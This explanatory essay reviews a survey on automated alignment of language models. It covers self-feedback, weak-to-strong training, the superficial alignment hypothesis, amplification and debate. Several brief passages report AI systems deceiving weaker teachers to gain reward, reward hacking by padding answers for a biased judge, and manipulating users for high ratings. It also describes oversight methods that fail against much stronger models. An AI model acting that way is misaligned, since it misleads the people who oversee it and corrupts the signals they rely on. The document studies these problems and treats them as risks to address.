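# Why automated alignment works and where it could fail: the survey by Boxi Cao and colleagues

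## What is automated alignment, and what does the survey ask about it?

Automated alignment is a family of methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with little human labelling. Developers build these models in two stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. A pretrained model knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. Automated alignment is post-training that uses examples or judgements mostly from models, rules or environments instead of human annotators.

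Annotators traditionally supplied two kinds of data. They wrote good replies to requests, such as a request for a plain explanation of how vaccines work, and the model learned to produce similar replies. They also compared several replies from the model and marked the one they preferred. Developers can train the model directly on those choices, using algorithms that make the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so. Or they can use the choices to build a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. This second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

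*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on aligning language models without most of this labour. Its thirteen authors worked at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academy's university and the technology company Alibaba. They posted the survey on 3 June 2024 and revised it on 17 July and 3 September. Boxi Cao is listed first, but Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu are equal first contributors. Most of the findings in the survey come from other researchers.

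Cao and colleagues give two reasons why human data will not be enough. First, it becomes more expensive as models improve. Once a model writes better answers than an ordinary annotator, only scarce and expensive experts can teach it anything, and each of their answers teaches it less. Second, people cannot reliably judge work beyond their own ability. An annotator who cannot follow either of two proofs will pick the one that looks better, and a model trained on such choices learns to produce answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

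More money can partly solve the problem of cost, but nobody can be hired to grade work that no human understands, so the argument about human judgement would hold even if labelling were free. In 2024 that argument was still largely a forecast, since models did better than general annotators but not specialists in the comparisons that Cao and colleagues cite. They expect humans to keep overseeing the system while machines produce most of the alignment signal.

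### Four replacements for the annotator

The survey classifies methods by where the replacement signal comes from. Some methods use only the model itself plus a built-in assumption, or inductive bias, about when to trust its output. One such assumption is that an answer the model reaches often is more likely to be right than one it reaches rarely. Suppose a model attempts a word problem forty times, and twenty-six attempts end in 18 while the rest end in various other answers. The developers keep the attempts that ended in 18 and train the model on them, without looking up the correct answer. This works as long as the model's mistakes also vary. If it makes the same mistake consistently, the wrong answer will be the most common one, and the developers will train the model on it.

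Imitation takes the signal from another model's behaviour. In one project, GPT-4 wrote replies to a set of instructions, and researchers trained a much smaller model on those replies. The teacher's quality limits how good the student can become this way, so imitating a stronger model doesn't help developers of the strongest one. Researchers are therefore interested in using weaker models to train stronger ones. Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

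With model feedback, another model grades answers instead of writing them. The reward model in RLHF is already a partial case, because it learns from a limited number of human comparisons and can then score any number of new replies. In a more automated version, a language model replaces the people who pick the better of two replies, and the reward model learns from its choices. Cao and colleagues report that this can match or beat training on human comparisons.

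Environment feedback comes from something the model acts on. For example, a model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the failures feed back into training. The category is loose, since it also includes public consultations about the principles a model should follow. Unlike a test run, which settles whether the code passed, a consultation is another form of human data, collected about principles instead of single answers. The survey includes a warning that a small group of participants may not represent society at large.

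Six of the survey's authors, all from the Institute of Software laboratory and not including Cao, later helped package such methods in an open-source toolkit. *AutoAlign* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the toolkit as a way to generate prompts, build training signals and retrain a model repeatedly through one interface.

Most of the survey is a catalogue of this kind. In its seventh section Cao and colleagues turn to why any of it should work, and put three questions:

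- What is the underlying mechanism of current alignment? A leading answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use.
- Why does self-feedback work? Self-feedback is a model's judgement or criticism of its own answers, which developers use to revise the answers or to train the model.
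- Why is weak-to-strong generalization feasible?

The answers affect what automated alignment can achieve. If post-training mostly selects a style, cheap automatic signals may be enough for that, but they will not make a model much more capable. If a model judges answers no better than it writes them, training it on its own judgments will reinforce its mistakes. The last two questions begin with "why", which assumes more than the evidence shows, because whether and when the methods work is still open. Cao and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models can usefully criticize their own work, and they concede that they do not know whether weak-to-strong training depends on special conditions.

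### A narrow sense of "alignment"

An AI system is usually called aligned when its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Cao and colleagues begin with this sense, citing the common formula that models should be helpful, harmless and honest. They narrow it considerably in a footnote in their third section, where they explain that they expect the model to keep improving its helpfulness, and that alignment in their discussion means "the post training process rather than steering the models".

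Under this definition, a method that raises a model's score on mathematics problems is a success in alignment. The higher score shows that the model can do more, but not how it will behave when a false answer would please the user or when it could get a high score by fooling the grader. Honesty may improve along with ability, but checking this requires measuring honesty separately, which an experiment scored only on correct answers does not do.

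The survey contains some hints that the two don't always improve together. Several studies found that a pretrained model's confidence can match its accuracy well, so that about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely are right. Training for helpfulness damages this match and can leave the model overconfident. In another study, which trained models on several objectives at once, strong models sometimes deceived their weaker teachers on one objective to gain reward on another. Cao and colleagues also worry that models trained by competing against copies of themselves could become more deceptive as they become more capable, though this is a concern about the future rather than a measured result.

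### Splitting a task that is too big to judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to judge unaided, and the term also covers the methods proposed for doing so. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, explain the difficulty in terms of where a training signal can come from. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can demonstrate or judge how to label photographs or drive a car well, but neither method works for designing a city's transit system. In such cases, developers tend to use a measurable proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

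Their remedy, iterated amplification, relies on task decomposition. In their own example, a person has to say which of two transit system designs is better. Training a model to copy the person's snap judgement would copy its errors, and training it on how real transit systems turn out would mean waiting about ten years for each data point. So the person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the current model answer these questions, each of which can be split again. For example, total cost includes construction cost, and to estimate that, one copy can look for comparable projects while another works out how this project differs from them. The person then weighs the answers, using value judgements as well as facts, and decides which design is better.

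That verdict becomes training data. Call the model M, and let Amp(M) stand for the person answering with M's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the core of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). At the start, M is useless, so Amp(M) is just the person working alone. M first learns to give the simple answers the person could give unaided. The person can then delegate those and handle slightly harder questions, which M learns to answer in a single step, and the process repeats with harder questions. If every question has five subquestions, a tree four levels deep has 5⁴ = 625 questions at the bottom, but the person sees only one split at a time.

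Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems. One was to find the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Another was to apply a shuffling rule many times, where sixteen applications can be split into eight, followed by eight more starting from that result. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct labels. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and every problem had a known way to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

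Cao and colleagues see iterated amplification as a promising route to scalable oversight and point to partial successes in summarizing whole books and repairing complex code. They attach three conditions. First, the hard part of the task must be divisible. Suppose the decisive fact about a transit design is that it will change where people live, which alters its costs, usefulness and risks all at once. Somebody has to notice this before anyone can turn it into a subquestion, and noticing it may take most of the effort.

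Errors must also not accumulate. If a verdict needs twenty subanswers to be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all twenty are right only about 36% of the time. In practice, small errors often don't change the verdict. A slightly wrong cost estimate, for example, seldom reverses the choice between two designs. In the toy experiments, accuracy fell only slightly with each extra level of splitting. Christiano and colleagues argue that the team of copies need not be efficient, because a single copy can learn from the team if the team does even somewhat better. This argument addresses waste better than error, since a team that is confidently wrong passes its mistakes on to the next round.

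The last condition is that enough of the work can run in parallel. If each step must wait for the one before, the training signal still arrives, but later, and Cao and colleagues call this a minor issue given how fast language models run. Christiano and colleagues do not require parallel work at all. It is difficult to prove or refute in the abstract that real tasks meet the two harder conditions, and Cao and colleagues ask for experiments. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, is a rival method with a similar aim.

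### The premise two years on

In 2024 Cao and colleagues wrote that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, still struggled with jobs that take a person several hours, but this is out of date. The evaluation group METR tracks agents' "time horizon", the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. It added much longer tasks in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week.

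These horizons describe tasks that favour agents, because METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that on research tasks of two to four hours inside OpenAI, agents finished 46% without human help. That is much better than agents did in 2024, but well below what a week-long horizon might suggest.

In areas where a machine can check the answer completely, AI has gone beyond what any human supervisor could grade. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines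 of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A version in ordinary prose runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网 (*“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, 2026). Within a day the developers of Lean and of its mathematical library had confirmed the proof.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to verify the proof. Lean checks that each step follows from the steps before it, and several independently written checkers also accepted the exported proof. One of them took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026). A proof checker would accept a valid proof of a wrongly written statement, so experts must still compare the formal statement with the intended one, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem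 in maths*. This was easy here because Alpöge used a definition already in Lean's library, which specialists had reviewed many times. The developers confirmed with two separate tools that the code proved exactly the statement intended, so human supervision was needed only for the one definition, and the environment checked the rest.

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. For example, there is no formal statement of what makes one transit system better than another, so a program can't check which is better. Much of the research that might make AI safer has the same problem. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff had to score the results by hand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had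 moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

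## Does alignment training teach a model anything new?

The leading answer in the survey is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from an experiment in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The hypothesis is that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. On this view, a pretrained model can already explain how vaccines work and lacks only the habit of answering a question with an explanation.

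If alignment training teaches a model little that is new, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 requests with good replies, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred its replies, or saw no clear difference, in 43% of cases against GPT-4 and 58% against Google's Bard. The model also did better than a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples.

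### The evidence in the survey

Cao and colleagues count LIMA among several projects that got good results from little data. They also cite a study in which models trained to imitate another model picked up its style but became no better at getting facts right or solving problems.

Comparing a model's predictions before and after post-training provides further support. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, ranking the possible next tokens at each position. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that pretrained and post-trained models rank the same token first at most positions. They differ mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and the differences shrink as the answer goes on. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the pretrained model behaves so similarly only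 when it continues from a suitable beginning. A few early tokens can determine whether an answer starts with a plan or a guess, so changing only a few positions can still have a large effect.

The survey's third kind of support is an experiment in *Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which shares five authors with the survey, including Boxi Cao. The researchers asked four pretrained models multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, then built three training sets of equal size for each model and subject. The first set contained questions the model already answered correctly. The second contained questions it got wrong, with the correct answers, and the third paired those same questions with the model's own wrong answers.

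Training on familiar correct answers worked best, but training on the model's own mistakes beat training on unfamiliar correct answers in 45 of the 48 comparisons. For example, one version of LLaMA-2 scored 52% on a set of medical questions after training on its own wrong answers to other medical questions, and 35% after training on the correct answers. Unfamiliar answers did much less damage when Ren and colleagues put the necessary facts into the training prompts, which suggests that the damage came from conflict with what the model had already learned. So short training on question-and-answer pairs is a poor way to add facts, though other kinds of post-training may still be able to add them.

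Cao and colleagues similarly caution that most of this research covers general conversation and standard language tasks. Other studies found that training in a specialist domain improves performance there, apparently by adding knowledge. Cao and colleagues leave the question open for code and mathematics.

### Performance that keeps rising

The hypothesis fits mathematics less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of a task and measured accuracy instead of preference. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling.

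They also trained two copies of one model, each on 1,000 examples. The copy trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, while the copy trained on examples from GSM8K's own training set solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of the problems and the more accurate GSM8K-trained model on 0.24%. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which relied on people's or GPT-4's preferences between replies.

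Another of their results fits the hypothesis better than they suggest. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining, then trained the model to reason in several steps, using data that contained none of this news. Its accuracy on the direct questions rose from 8% to 32%. The model can't have learned the events from that training, so it must have used its existing knowledge better or guessed better.

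Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found that how much of alignment is superficial depends on the task. They counted as superficial whatever a pretrained model can gain when only its final layer changes, which turns its internal state into a choice of word. This was enough to make the model safe and non-toxic on their tests, but it left a gap in mathematics and in avoiding common falsehoods. With only 13 safety examples in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. This suggests that even in safety, a model may learn to refuse more easily than it learns to recognize when it should.

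### Measuring what training adds

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert in 2025, took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples, and objected that it doesn't. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to settle this. They propose measuring how much information it takes to get good performance from a model.

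A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches at least that score on average. C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model with weights θ. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low.

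A program that solved 72% of the GSM8K math problems from scratch would need to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Without any adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. But a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a 90-word paragraph, raised one of them, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%.

The shortest programs in the study mostly work by placing a few solved examples in front of each new question. The model compresses these examples, so predictable text takes few bits. A word to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The script for this method takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits for the examples. That is too few to teach arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already be in the weights.

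Under this definition, performance can keep rising even if the hypothesis is true. A program about 275 times as long, the size of a single photograph, raises OLMo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improve on that. The last few points may need far more information than the first large gain, which needs little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to Chen and colleagues by showing that retraining only the final layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so that method's failure on mathematics doesn't show that mathematics needs a deep change.

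This is a good answer to the objection about levelling off, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program or how high a score has to be, so it is hard to see what result would refute the hypothesis. They can only find upper limits on complexity, since a shorter program may always exist. They also count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. They produced some of their programs by training on 395,000 solved problems, and a developer without correct labels might never find an equally short program.

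They also compared models at different stages of training. For the smaller OLMo3-7B, the best reachable GSM8K score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, but reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because the model already performed near its best. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

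However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data included training material for both benchmarks in this comparison, so part of the effect may come from practice for these benchmarks. Post-training also raised the best score. SmolLM3, another model in the study, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and no program they tried raised the pretrained version's score that high. Either post-training added something, or their search missed a better program.

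### Eliciting an ability or creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a way to classify such gains. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can already produce any proof or program. Li and Liu therefore focus on what it can produce within a realistic number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this range more reliable, and creates one if it extends the range.

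Elicitation alone can produce large gains. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good answers while penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a particular wrong answer half the time, and the right answer has a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, the right answer's probability is multiplied by about 148 before rescaling, and the wrong answer is still more than three times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the right answer becomes 44 times as likely as the wrong one. The model's benchmark score would jump, even though it could already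 produce the right answer before training.

A long chain of reasoning can be different. If a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it produces a complete solution about once in a trillion attempts, so training almost never has a correct solution to reward. If something checks each step, the model needs only about two attempts per step. Li and Liu count this as creation, because the checking lets the model reach solutions that ordinary sampling would practically never produce. Training on solutions from a search or a stronger model can have the same effect. The source of the candidate answers therefore matters much more than whether developers use reinforcement learning or imitation.

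To check whether training taught a model a new behaviour or brought out one it already had, researchers can sample the pretrained model many times and see whether the behaviour ever appears. A higher benchmark score after training is not enough to distinguish the two. Li and Liu report no experiments, though, and where their boundary falls depends on the number of samples, since an ability that doesn't appear in a hundred attempts may appear in a million.

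### Inside the model

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions to look for what had changed inside them. In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared their answers with those of probes, simple classifiers trained to find the correct answer in a model's internal states. Both were scored with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when answers tend to be the opposite of the correct ones.

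The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below, and post-training lowered their scores by 0.34 on average, though the effect varied with the model and the wording of the question. Post-training helped on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true from false perfectly in every pretrained model on these statements, but the pretrained Apertus model's own answers scored −0.88. Apertus's answers were also perfect after the first stage of post-training.

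Post-training made little difference to ordinary factual statements. The pretrained models' answers about these already reflected most of what the probes could find, so the models were limited by what they knew. This is what we would expect if post-training mostly elicits knowledge a model already has.

To find out where the change happens, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other while both processed the same prompt. Halfway through the pretrained OLMo 2, replacing the states at the words after a negated statement raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26, about the level of the trained version. For the authorship task, replacing the states at the text itself had no effect at this depth. So by the middle of the network, the difference lay mostly in how the model used the text to answer. Earlier in the network, however, replacing the states at the negated statement itself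 produced up to 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, so training had also changed how the model represented the statement.

Laubrock calls this partial support for the hypothesis. The evidence covers yes-or-no judgements about a text given to the model. The copying experiments used only two models for authorship and four for negation. Writing a proof or a program may depend on post-training in other ways.

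### How good do the signals have to be?

If post-training mostly elicits behaviour the model already has, the training signal has to pick out the right behaviour but doesn't have to demonstrate it. Automated alignment can therefore tolerate random errors in a judge more easily than bias. In the example with the rare right answer, suppose the grader gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. The right answer's average advantage falls from 1 point to 0.4, and it is no longer the more likely answer at β = 0.1, but it is at β = 0.05. If the grader consistently prefers the wrong answer, no value of β helps, and weakening the penalty makes the right answer even less likely.

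Pretraining still limits what such signals can achieve. They can't supply a fact the model never learned or reward a solution it never produces. To get past these limits, developers need a source of new information or a way to check intermediate steps, such as a proof checker. In tasks that have neither, these signals may make a model more reliable without making it much more capable.

Training on correct labels can still elicit a rule that fails on other kinds of text. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles to the training data of OLMo 2. On new articles, the model's d′, a measure of how well it distinguished AI-written from human-written text, rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 for a model trained on random labels. It also improved on textbook summaries. On chat messages, its d′ fell to −0.58, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned to rely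 on features that distinguish AI-written news from human news, and in chats those features indicate the opposite. Laubrock could detect this because the correct answers for the chats were known. Developers who train a model on cases that people can judge, and then use it on cases they can't, would have no correct answers to check against.

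## Can models judge answers well enough to replace human judges?

Developers who have no correct answers to check against can ask a model to judge responses, often the same model that wrote them. Cao and colleagues describe two opposing views of this self-feedback.

Optimists argue that a model contains knowledge it can use to judge an answer but not to write one. People are often in this position. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia, for example, may still know that it isn't Sydney. Studies in the survey found that models sometimes reject an answer they have just given, and that some of their knowledge appears only in their criticism. This doesn't prove that the judgement is better than the answer, since the rejection may be the mistake. Another argument is that judging means following instructions, such as "score this answer from one to five", so a model that learns to follow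 instructions should also become a better judge. Some experiments with repeated self-training support this.

Sceptics point to reasoning tasks on which models became less accurate after correcting themselves, because they couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. In some apparent successes, the model had help from a stronger model or correct labels. GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other, but model judges were also biased towards answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. This evidence comes from models of 2024 and earlier. Developers can catch position bias by swapping the order of the answers and asking again. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A judge's preference for its own writing matters less when it wrote all the candidates, though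 it can still inflate their scores.

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may still be unreliable in training. Its instructions usually stay the same while the model it grades keeps learning. If the judge slightly favors long answers, the model can earn more reward by padding its answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores better without doing the task better. Cao and colleagues suggest improving the judge alongside the model, for example by training the two against each other.

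They also argue that a model can judge well only if its confidence matches its accuracy. Post-training weakens this match, partly because learning the expected format can also make a model more confident in its answers. Repeated training on its own outputs also pushes its probabilities towards the extremes. Suppose a pretrained model is 90% confident in one answer and 60% confident in another, and is right about that often at each level. If post-training makes it 99% confident in both, its confidence no longer helps in choosing between them.

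### When revision does more harm than good

Even a critic that finds real mistakes can make a model worse. Cao and colleagues point out that revision helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. It fixes 6 and spoils 7, leaving 69 right. If only 60 had been right at the start, revision at the same rates would have fixed 8 and spoiled 6.

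In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers it spoils. Revision helps when f(1 − p) > sp, or equivalently when p < f/(f + s). In the example, this limit is two thirds. For a given f, a more accurate model needs a critic that spoils a smaller share of right answers, because there are more of them to spoil.

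Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, counted how many logic puzzle answers Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fixed and spoiled when it revised them. Before revision, 59 of 100 answers were right. One revision fixed 27 of the 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of the right ones, leaving 74 right. If these rates held, accuracy would level off at about 76%, so another revision would gain only about two answers. The smaller Gemma 3 1B spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed.

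### Training a model on its own verdicts

The main question in this June 2026 Google study was how close a model trained without outside labels can come to one trained on correct labels. The model is given puzzles in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and it has to work out who is who from their statements. There are four possible combinations with two people and 256 with eight. An answer counts only if it identifies everyone correctly.

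The same model served as generator and verifier. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. If at least 60% of the verdicts agreed, the researchers labeled the answer right or wrong accordingly. Otherwise, they discarded it. They then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a more complex version, the verifier explained what was wrong, the generator revised its answer up to four times, and the training data paired a rejected answer with its accepted revision. Other versions repeated the training or moved on to larger puzzles.

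The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Unless it notes otherwise, the models trained only on puzzles with two or three people.

| Training | 4B, all puzzles | 4B, 6–8 people | 12B, all puzzles | 12B, 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 | 47.5 | 24.4 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7 | 17.5 | 51.1 | 26.2 |
| Own verdicts with revision | 42.2 | 17.1 | 52.8 | 27.5 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
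| Own verdicts, then again on 4–5 people | 44.8 | 20.6 | – | – |
| Correct labels, one round | 46.6 | 21.4 | 53.6 | 27.0 |
| Correct labels, then again on 4–5 people | 53.3 | 28.2 | – | – |

With self-training, the 4B model reached at most 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when trained on correct labels. The 12B model came much closer, with 52.8% compared with 53.6%, but its correct-label score came from one round of training, while the 4B model's came from two stages. When both models were trained for one round, revision achieved 72% of the gain from correct labels in the 4B model and 87% in the 12B model, but it didn't improve the 1B model.

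Size seems to help, but it isn't the only factor. Qwen2.5 7B, from another family, is larger than Gemma 3 4B, but it improved only from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when it was given correct labels. That is 16% of the possible gain. It was also worse at the puzzles at the start, and Qi and colleagues suggest that a model has to solve roughly 30% of them before its verdicts carry more signal than noise.

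On the hardest puzzles, the 12B model did as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained on correct labels, but neither method raised its score by much more than three points. The two methods matched partly because training on easy puzzles helped little with hard ones. The 4B model gained much more on the hardest puzzles when it also trained on four- and five-person puzzles with correct labels. It reached the same overall 53.3% when it used its own verdicts for the small puzzles and correct labels only for the larger ones. With correct labels for the small puzzles and its own verdicts for the larger ones, it reached 48.0% at best. This suggests saving scarce correct labels for the harder problems.

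The 4B verifier was surprisingly poor. On a balanced set of 100 right and wrong answers, it judged 55 correctly, barely better than guessing, and 72 after a round of training. Training could still work because it mostly elicited solutions the model could already produce. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles the model solved on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

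Gains were also small outside the puzzles. After training on its own verdicts about a broad set of reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on competition mathematics problems and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on grade-school ones. Qi and colleagues suspect the verifier can't reliably distinguish a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one. They couldn't confirm this, because many of the training problems had no answer that a program could check.

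### Judging the critique instead of the answer

If a judge can't assess an answer unaided, other people or models can help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose using critiques of critiques. Xinyu Lu and Yaojie Lu worked on both this paper and the survey. The process starts with two solutions to a question. Two critics each compare the solutions and give their own answer. A second-level critic then reads the solutions and critiques and gives another answer, and further levels work in the same way. The researchers hope each level is easier than the one below. For example, someone checking a critique of a long proof can start from the step the critic complained about instead of searching the whole proof for the weak step.

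Wen and colleagues first tried this with 32 graduates, who answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people working alone to 82.5% for first-level critics, 90.6% for second-level critics and 93.8% for third-level critics. A second-level verdict builds on four earlier pieces of work, so it is fairer to compare it with a majority vote among first-level critics that takes the same total effort. That vote reached 86.6% in mathematics. Across the five subjects, second-level critics scored zero to four points higher than the vote, a difference of fewer than three questions. Much of the improvement over a single person therefore came from pooling more work.

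The method also helped people judge models that were better than them at the task. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5 72B scored 63.3%. People scored 68.8% when they judged the model's solutions (the first level) and 70.3% when they judged its critiques (the second level). Their score fell to 65.6% at the third level, and third-level scores were below second-level ones in three of the four combinations of model and subject. These results support adding a level or two, but they don't support the idea that judging keeps getting easier.

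Models did worse as critics. On questions that Qwen2.5 14B often got wrong, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong solution, and 1.1% of the time after reading two wrong ones. A critic that mostly follows the solutions it reads can't catch a mistake that appears in all of them.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and rebut each other over several rounds. A weaker judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In training, the winner would receive the reward. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Cao and colleagues compare it to Go, where even experts may not know who is ahead midway through a game, but a beginner can see who won at the end. The comparison makes debate look better than it is, because the rules of Go determine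 the winner, while a debate may end with two arguments that the judge still can't assess.

The judge's task varies across debate experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, told the debaters which answers to defend and studied how judges and debaters of many ability levels fared against each other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate could supply reward labels. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

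*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and in many of the model tests they used instructions to plant one.

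#### How far a weak judge can reach

Engels and colleagues rated each model as a judge and as a debater on the Elo scale from chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debater's is D, the judge's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)), so a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. Encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. From the fitted trends, the researchers calculated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. A judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so debate provides almost no oversight with a gap that large.

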